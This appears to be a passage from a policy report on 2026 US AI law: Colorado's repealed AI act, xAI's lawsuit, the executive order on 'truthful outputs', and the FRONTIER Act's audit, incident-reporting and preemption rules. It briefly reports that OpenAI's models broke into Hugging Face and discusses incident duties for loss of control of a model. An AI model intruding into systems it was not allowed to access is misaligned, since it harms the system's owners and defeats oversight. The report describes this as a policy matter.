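Tightening a safeguard is the least clear case. The statutes don't limit "modified" to changes that make a model more dangerous, but a framework could reasonably limit its threshold to such changes. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 with its new classifier, it kept the name and described the change in a public post. Requiring a full transparency report for every filter adjustment would give developers a reason to delay fixing weaknesses, contrary to the laws' purpose.

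Timing could cause more trouble than writing the report. California requires the report no later than the modified model's release. If a state's law took effect on signing, as the Illinois therapy act did, a developer that had to fine-tune a version for that state would need to finish its risk assessment before releasing it. Until then, the developer could use a filter or turn off the feature in that state. If the new version did need its own report, the developer could take most of the text from the national model's report and add a section on the altered weights and the tests it had repeated.

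## Colorado's AI Act and the claim that it changes what models say

Companies have handled chatbot laws by changing instructions, filters or availability in particular states. Critics of Colorado's 2024 AI act claim that it would have forced developers to alter the models themselves, for customers everywhere. President Trump singled it out in an executive order, and xAI sued to stop it. Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect.

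### What the 2024 act required

Senate Bill 24-205 targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. It covered "high-risk" systems, which made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident's access to education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or essential government services. The act had no computing threshold, so a small résumé-screening program could be high-risk, while a frontier model was high-risk only if somebody used it for such decisions.

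The act divided duties between developers, which build a system, and deployers, the businesses that use it. Suppose a Denver hospital ranked applicants for nursing jobs with a tool from a software company. The company had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination arising from the tool's "intended and contracted uses", according to the passages quoted in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The company also had to tell the hospital about those risks and how it had tested for them, and publish a summary on its website. If it learned that the tool had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The hospital needed a risk-management policy and impact assessments. Each violation could cost $20,000, and only the attorney general could sue.

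The act did not count it as discrimination to use a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This exemption later became central to the lawsuit.

### Delay and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 "with reservations", objecting that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. Within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor promised to revise it. In August 2025 Weiser called it "really problematic", but the legislature only delayed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

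A working group that Polis convened proposed a narrower law in March 2026. Lawmakers introduced a similar bill on May 1 (Law and the Workplace, *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, 2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

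The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the developer's duty to prevent discrimination. Developers must instead tell deployers the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, give them instructions for human review, and notify them of material updates. Deployers must tell people beforehand that they use such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

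PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its outcomes. That description may be fair for deployers, but for developers the new law is a retreat, because it removes the duty most likely to affect how a model behaves.

Developers still have some financial reason to test for bias. 葉 (2026) reported in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that developers and deployers will share liability according to fault in discrimination suits under state law. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the law voids contract clauses that would make one party pay for the other's discriminatory use of the technology.

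General chatbots fall outside the law if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. xAI's consumer terms already forbid customers from using Grok to make high-stakes automated decisions about people's credit, jobs or housing, so the consumer version may need little more than a wording change. Its enterprise terms have no such ban. xAI reports that businesses use Grok to help decide whether consumers get refunds, and that it is gaining customers in lending, insurance and housing. If it sells Grok for those purposes, it will owe its Colorado customers the documentation.

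### The attorney general's proposed rules

Weiser's department issued draft rules in August 2026, revised them on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. The rules cover both the decision-making law and a separate new law on chatbots, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services Act.

Much of the argument concerns when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Suppose a recruiter at the Denver hospital sees a nurse's low score, reads her application and rejects her. The draft presumes that the score influenced the rejection because the recruiter reviewed it and it matched the outcome. The hospital could rebut this by showing, for example, that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the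 presumption treats agreement as causation. The objection has some merit, but without the presumption a hospital could more easily escape the law by having someone approve whatever the tool recommended.

The draft would also require deployers to name the data brokers and other sources used in a decision, and to give the person the final score on request. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The department has offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Technology and banking groups also complained of possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules on decision tools and chatbots.

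The decision-making rules that the Chamber disputes concern notices, records and human review. A hospital chain operating in Colorado and Utah might have to send different rejection letters in each state but could use the same model in both.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Weiser in Colorado's federal district court on April 9, 2026, on six counts. Two rely on the First Amendment. xAI argues that its choices in training Grok are protected expression, so the duty to prevent discrimination would compel it to change its message, and that the disclosure duties would compel it to speak. Two more counts concern interstate commerce. The remaining two allege that the act was unconstitutionally vague and that its diversity exemption denied people the equal protection of the laws.

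The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department said it was relying on equal protection, and it objected both to the diversity exemption and to requiring companies to guard against unintentional disparities (Justice Department, 2026). Weiser did not oppose the intervention.

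Three days later, at the request of all three parties, a magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed in that legislative session, until the court rules on a preliminary injunction. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after that ruling. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of Colorado's rules to ask for the injunction. If Weiser adopted them on December 31, xAI's deadline would be January 28, 2027, so Colorado probably won't be able to punish violations from the new law's first weeks.

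The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, last updated on November 16, shows no injunction request, no answer from Colorado and no ruling on any claim. Most of xAI's complaint challenges provisions that no longer exist, and the judge's order allows xAI to amend it. xAI's objections to compelled disclosure and to regulation beyond Colorado's borders could carry over to the new law.

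### The argument about truthful outputs

Trump wrote in the executive order he signed on December 11, 2025, that Colorado's act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He set up the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify the onerous ones, including any that require models "to alter their truthful outputs". States with onerous laws could lose some federal broadband money.

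The president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so he also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws of this kind. Experts who briefed state legislators in January 2026 expected litigation over the order, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

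The FTC responded with a proposed policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) noted that a federal proposal named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. If courts accepted the FTC's view, a state could require developers to make an adjustment that the federal government treats as deception. Telling customers about the adjustment might resolve the conflict, since they are unlikely to be deceived about a change they have been told about.

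The order's argument is strongest when a disparity reflects an accurate prediction. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 8% of borrowers in one group and 5% in another will default, and both predictions prove right. Forcing the two predictions to match would make at least one of them wrong.

The act covered only unlawful impacts. Discrimination law often lets a business keep a practice that produces a disparity if the practice is necessary and no less discriminatory alternative would work as well, so the lender might have been allowed to keep its accurate model. But the act didn't specify how much care was reasonable. xAI warns that developers might overcorrect, and a company facing a penalty of $20,000 per violation might well have done so.

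Weiser has not made this or any other defense in court, because the case stopped before his answer was due. According to xAI's complaint, he announced that he would challenge the executive order if the administration withheld money from Colorado over the act. He had also agreed that the act needed fixing, and the legislature's eventual fix removed the duty that the order attacked.

### Whether a developer would have had to retrain its model

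xAI claims that "every technique" for meeting the 2024 act's duty of care would require altering a model's training data, its internal architecture or its fine-tuning. The same paragraph of its complaint goes on to cite research on rewriting system prompts, which changes none of those. Elsewhere the complaint lists system prompts and filters on finished outputs among the ways that developers impose guardrails.

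The hospital could have done much to reduce the disparity itself, without changing the model's weights. Suppose 200 people under 50 and 200 older people applied for nursing jobs, and the tool selected 60 of the younger applicants (30%) and 30 of the older ones (15%) for interviews. The hospital finds that the tool is favoring recent graduates, so it removes graduation dates from the applications and instructs the model to score only licenses, specialties and availability. The tool now selects 50 younger applicants (25%) and 40 older ones (20%). The older group's selection rate has risen from half of the younger group's to four-fifths, which meets a common rule of thumb in American employment law.

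The second ranking is not false either. A ranking of nurses is a judgment about who should get an interview, and the hospital has changed the criteria. If graduation dates did predict good nursing, dropping them would make the ranking somewhat less accurate, but the model would not be misstating any fact.

Other biases would be harder to remove. If a model scored identical applications differently whenever the name changed, even under careful instructions, the hospital could hide the names. But it couldn't easily hide a gap for maternity leave or the name of a women's college. The developer might then need to fine-tune the model further, though it probably wouldn't need a new main training run. It could apply the result to its national model, sell a separate version for hiring, or, because the act was limited to "intended and contracted uses", stop selling the model for hiring.

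One good argument supports the claim that xAI would have had to change its products nationwide. The act protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so a clinic in Utah might use Grok in a decision about a visitor from Denver, and checking the location of the clinic's computer wouldn't reveal that the act protected the patient. However, the clinic normally has the patient's home address, and could use a different procedure for Colorado residents or avoid using Grok for them.

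xAI also already plans different versions for different customers. Its complaint quotes an announcement of "government-optimized foundation models" for a federal defense agency. Colorado's act might have led a developer to make one change everywhere because that was cheaper, but its text didn't require this.

### The limit on regulating beyond a state's borders

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not interfere too much with that commerce even when Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant commerce clause. Courts mainly use it to stop states from favoring their own businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive relative to its local benefits.

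Companies also used to argue that a state law was almost automatically invalid if its practical effect was to control business elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a case about California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small spaces. California imports nearly all its pork, and producers complained that because cuts from a single pig go to many states, they would have to change their farms for everybody. AI developers make the same complaint about having one national model.

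All nine justices refused to strike down the ban merely because it affected farms in other states. The producers also lost under *Pike*, five to four, but the five disagreed about why. Some thought judges can't weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral concerns, and some thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial enough burden. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted against the producers, thought the burden was substantial, as did the four dissenters. A company with good evidence of its costs could therefore still win a *Pike* case.

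*Ross* also left in place the rule against favoring local businesses, and it set apart laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere by people with no connection to the state. xAI relies on that distinction. It notes that it has no offices in Colorado, and it cites a 2022 appeals ruling against a Minnesota law that covered bullion traders' dealings with Minnesota residents anywhere in the world. It also cites a 1999 decision by the appeals court that covers Colorado, which said that the internet, like railways and highways, needs consistent national rules.

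Both rulings are older than *Ross*, and xAI does have connections to Colorado, since its complaint reports many registered users and business customers there. Its best example is the Colorado resident treated at an out-of-state clinic. A court could accept that example and hold only that the act doesn't apply in such cases. Under *Pike*, xAI predicts "significant economic and engineering investment" but doesn't estimate the cost.

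Scholars and lawyers disagree about how far these limits should go. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, have argued that state AI laws with heavy out-of-state costs and small local benefits are open to challenge. In 2001, the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes argued that courts were too quick to assume that online businesses couldn't tell where their users were. Their reasoning also applies to AI services that already vary by place. The cheaper it is for a company to follow a state's rule only in that state, the weaker its claim that the state is regulating the whole country.

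### How a disclosure law would fare

A commerce-clause challenge to California's SB 53 would probably be weaker than xAI's case against Colorado. To show that Colorado was regulating outsiders, xAI listed the headquarters of four leading developers (itself, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). All four are in California, so SB 53 is their home state's law. Its costs are also small, because the major developers already published safety frameworks. A developer with no customers, staff or computers in California would have a better argument, since SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers that operate in the state, but few frontier developers are likely to fit that description.

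The First Amendment challenge is more serious. Courts have been more willing to uphold compelled disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, such as calorie counts. A model's release date easily qualifies, but a summary of how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe is partly opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the state probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. California could answer that SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their own tests and procedures in their own terms.

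The closest existing case concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their generative AI training data, covering 12 categories of information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, to overturn it (Goodwin 2026). A district judge refused to block the law, and xAI had appealed by the spring of 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The appeal could clarify how much factual detail a state can require developers to disclose about a model.

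No developer is known to have challenged SB 53. The day after suing over AB 2013, xAI declared that it complied with SB 53. Some supporters of the executive order treat transparency separately, and the America First Policy Institute wants federal policy to distinguish it from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". But the order also told the Commerce Department to look for disclosure laws that may violate the First Amendment, so the administration could still challenge SB 53.

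## Bills in Congress to replace state laws

If the courts do not strike down SB 53 and the two laws modeled on it, only Congress can override them. Congress can pass a law that displaces conflicting state laws, and it can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which is the most any state may demand.

Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and Ohio then passed a law allowing only 24. Under a floor, Ohio's law would stand, and developers would probably report every incident within 24 hours because one procedure is simpler than two. Under a ceiling, Ohio's law would have no effect. A floor therefore lets the strictest state keep setting the de facto national standard, while a ceiling lets Congress set it. The car emissions rules are a ceiling with an exception for California.

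### The moratorium and the White House recommendations

The first serious attempt came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years, without creating federal safety rules to replace them. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

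In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a law to displace state AI laws that impose undue burdens. It argued that states should not regulate model development but should keep general laws, such as those against fraud. It opposed creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and did not ask for audits or published safety frameworks.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted a bill that combines preemption of state laws with wider liability for developers. The National Law Review reports that the bill would let the federal government, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs sue developers over defective designs or a failure to warn. A family harmed by a model could therefore sue, whereas only attorneys general can sue under California's frontier law.

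### The two Obernolte-Trahan proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, turning their rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national ones. In return, states could not regulate AI model development for three years.

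The draft also covered more than catastrophic risk. It would have displaced AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is fighting in court, and part of another California law that requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. For watermarks, the draft offered only voluntary federal standards.

Groups representing industry, labor and civil society opposed the Obernolte-Trahan bill, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it a "disastrous proposal". The Institute for Law & AI judged the draft the best attempt at a federal framework so far, but thought Congress should pass a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

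The next version, the FRONTIER Act, moved in that direction. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. One of those sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited the incident as the kind that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

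| | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must do | Nothing | Publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, undergo audits, hire licensed verifiers | Much the same, but only the very largest need licensed verifiers |
| State laws displaced | Most laws regulating AI | Laws specifically regulating model development | "New substantive obligations" about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
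| For how long | Ten years | Three years | No end date |
| Who enforces | No federal duties to enforce | US and state attorneys general | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the states but classifies companies differently. It defines a large frontier developer as a company that, with its affiliates, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A company that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million would be exempt from the main duties in all three states but would need an audit under the federal bill.

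A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same three years. It must also hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier reports at least every six months. It judges whether the company's precautions are good enough, which no state law requires an auditor to do. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could fail even if it fully followed its own framework.

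The bill would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorized access to its weights, even if no one is hurt. Once a company has good reason to believe such an incident has happened, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million.

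State attorneys general who opt in would receive these reports and could sue under the federal act. That would help states such as Ohio that have no frontier law. But a state suit would have to wait for any federal suit over the same violations to end.

The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other route. This limit looks like a response to the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the government could argue that an order based on export controls rests on a different ground.

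An emergency order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", or to particular uses or channels of access. The federal government could therefore require a developer to treat some customers differently from others, which no state frontier law requires.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. According to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026), evaluators would have needed no license, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

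### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

Section 9 of the act bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

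The text doesn't name those laws, and the word "new" is ambiguous. If it means obligations that states create after the federal act, the three existing laws would survive. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, a state might still enforce a duty that exactly matches a federal one. The word "enforce" suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing laws, and a court would probably consider their summary, but a company that stopped filing with California as soon as the act passed would be taking a risk.

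On the sponsors' reading, the act would also leave a gap between state and federal rules. If it became law on June 1, 2027, section 9 would apply at once, but developers would have until June 1, 2028, to publish a federal framework and hire a federal auditor. During that year, no state could enforce its framework rules, and Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, would not start. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had warned about this sequence in OpenAI's June blueprint, which would displace state laws before the methods and assessors meant to replace them exist. Delaying section 9 until the federal duties begin would fix most of the problem.

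Section 9's limits on state law also protect every company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations. If a developer trained a model with a tenth of that computing power and it proved dangerously good at biology, the federal act would require nothing of the developer, and no state could require it to publish its risk tests. The Commerce Department may raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

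Outside those three areas, states would keep a good deal of power. The act preserves general laws, such as the unfair-competition and nuisance laws that California used to sue OpenAI, as well as rules on how businesses use AI and on the protection of minors. Rules on companion chatbots and AI therapy would therefore mostly still differ from state to state. AB 2013 would probably survive, since summaries of training data are mostly unrelated to catastrophic risk. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they are not disclosures by a developer.

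A state might even be able to prescribe a safeguard or ban the release of a dangerous model, as New York's 2025 bill would have done, because a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Developers would reply that Congress meant only the commerce secretary to have that power, but the clause making emergency orders exclusive mentions only federal officials. Another clause preserves states' power over the use of AI only if they impose no duties on developers about training or release. This suggests that the sponsors assumed states couldn't impose such duties, though they didn't clearly forbid it.

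The FRONTIER Act would remove the differences between state laws that require developers to submit extra filings, but it might leave in place state rules that could make them offer different versions of a model. If California adopted the mandatory safety standards that the governor's office proposed in November, developers might have to challenge them in court even if the federal act were in force.

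### What a patchwork costs

Supporters of preemption mostly argue that differing state laws are costly to follow. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, contrasts its uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork". Three states have frontier safety laws, and those laws mostly match.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, published a widely cited estimate of what differing state technology laws cost. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022) projected that if many more states passed privacy laws like California's, the laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years.

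The trillion-dollar estimate doesn't cover frontier safety laws, which didn't exist in 2022. Privacy laws affect almost any business that keeps customer records, including many small ones, while the main duties in the frontier laws fall on a handful of the richest technology companies. The estimate may be a fair warning about privacy laws, but it is very weak evidence about the cost of SB 53.

If a large developer paid $1.92 million for its Illinois audit and $1 million in fees to each of New York and Illinois, and employed three people at $400,000 each to handle state filings, it would spend $5.12 million a year. Ten such developers would spend about $51 million, or roughly 0.05% of the think tank's annual figure. Every number here is a guess, but a total ten times higher would still be about half a percent.

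The FRONTIER Act would save only part of this money. The hypothetical San Francisco developer that sends 15 filings to state offices in 2028 would send about ten under the federal act, if the three states' attorneys general opted in. Four would be quarterly risk summaries, one would be an ownership statement, and five would be copies of the audit report. The developer would also pay one fee instead of two, but would still need the audit. If it counted as very large, it would also have to pay for at least two reports a year from a verifier. At the same price as the audit, two reports would cost $3.84 million, more than the federal act could save the developer in fees and filing.

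The federal act would make frontier regulation more demanding, so the argument that it would make regulation cheaper is weak. The act could still be a good idea, because the verifier might be worth far more than it costs.

The cost argument is stronger as a warning that many more states might later require their own audits. State laws on chatbots and automated decisions already create compliance costs because they differ in substance. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place, so it wouldn't remove the more expensive differences between states.

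### Replies from states and safety groups

Many state officials object to preemption regardless of any savings. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed an earlier Federal Communications Commission effort to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The article also reports that analysts warned in April that a federal law could become a ceiling on regulation and weaken protections for workers and consumers.

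Some critics changed their minds after the July bill narrowed the preemption of state laws. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now supports the act because it leaves states their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. OpenAI also supports the act, CBS News reported in September (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026).

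Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The second objection is a little too broad, because the act lets any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an engineer who knew that a company had misled its auditor could not use this channel. The act also doesn't protect whistleblowers from being fired, though the June draft protected them from retaliation.

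### How the state laws can accept a federal rule

The three state laws already have deemed-compliance clauses, which let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's own if officials have designated that federal rule. These clauses can avoid duplicate duties without preemption.

| | What a federal rule can replace | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reporting | At least as strict as the state's reporting rule |
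| New York | Incident reporting | Officials must designate the rule |
| Illinois | The whole act, including the audit | Must require comparable audits |

California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow to meet SB 53's reporting requirement. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule can then report to the federal government instead of the state. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks SB 53, so California's attorney general can still sue.

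No state is known to have designated a federal rule. Congress hasn't passed a frontier law for them to choose.

The FRONTIER Act would be an obvious candidate for designation. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's 15 days and its definition of an incident is broader, so a designation by California should be easy to justify. The question would be harder in Illinois, where officials would have to decide whether the federal and state audits were comparable. The two share much of their wording, but the federal audit covers only the developer's compliance with its own framework, and the Illinois audit covers more.

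If all three states designated the act, developers would have to report incidents only to the Commerce Department, and could meet Illinois's other requirements by following the federal ones. They would still have to send the quarterly summaries to California and New York, and register with New York. Designation would do much of what section 9 is supposed to do. The main difference is that the states would keep control afterward. If a later Congress weakened the federal rules, California could withdraw its designation, but under section 9 it would have to wait for Congress to change the law again.

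The drawback for developers is that each state decides whether to accept federal reports in place of its own, and a future state law might not allow it. A company planning several years ahead would understandably prefer a federal law that bars stricter state rules. Congress could meet part of that concern by setting minimum federal standards and requiring states to accept federal reports.

### From company policy to federal bill

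Much of the FRONTIER Act began as voluntary company practices. States wrote some of these practices into law, and the bill's sponsors then borrowed from those laws.

| Duty | Earlier company practice | State version | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic from 2023, then 11 others | California first | Commerce Department sets minimum contents |
| Report on each new model | System cards | California first; machine-readable in Illinois | Machine-readable |
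| Incident report | No common practice | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years in New York, every year in Illinois | Every year |
| Compliance audit | Some outside reviews | Illinois | Close to Illinois's wording |
| Licensed verifier | None | None of the three | At least two reports a year from the very largest developers' verifiers |

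The federal bill copies small details from New York's law, including its rule on which owners a company must list in its ownership statement. To send its risk summaries on a schedule other than every three months, a developer would need the Commerce Department's agreement under the bill, just as it needs the New York office's agreement under the state law.

Some of these duties began as company practices, such as writing frameworks and system cards that describe a company's own safety work. State legislatures added others, such as registration and audits, that let outsiders check that work. The federal bill would also let the Commerce Department decide what a framework must contain and let the commerce secretary suspend a model, powers that none of the three laws gives any official.

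A federal minimum would change SB 53's basic approach, because a promise vague enough to satisfy California's law might fall below it. A developer would then have to strengthen its framework for the whole country, even if no state required it.

### After the midterms

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. The House sent it to its commerce and science committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

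Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the results won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Trahan will be in the majority, and Senator Maria Cantwell, who has proposed her own framework, is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee as its senior Democrat.

The new majority will still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. His administration wants states out of AI development and in March opposed creating a federal rulemaking body, while the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official write rules. Many of the Democrats' allies in the states want a federal law that imposes strong duties and lets states pass stricter ones. OpenAI and the six sponsors have shown that a compromise can attract support from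 both parties, but neither the White House nor the state attorneys general have much reason to accept it quickly.

In the meantime, developers have to prepare for the state laws. Those in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets.
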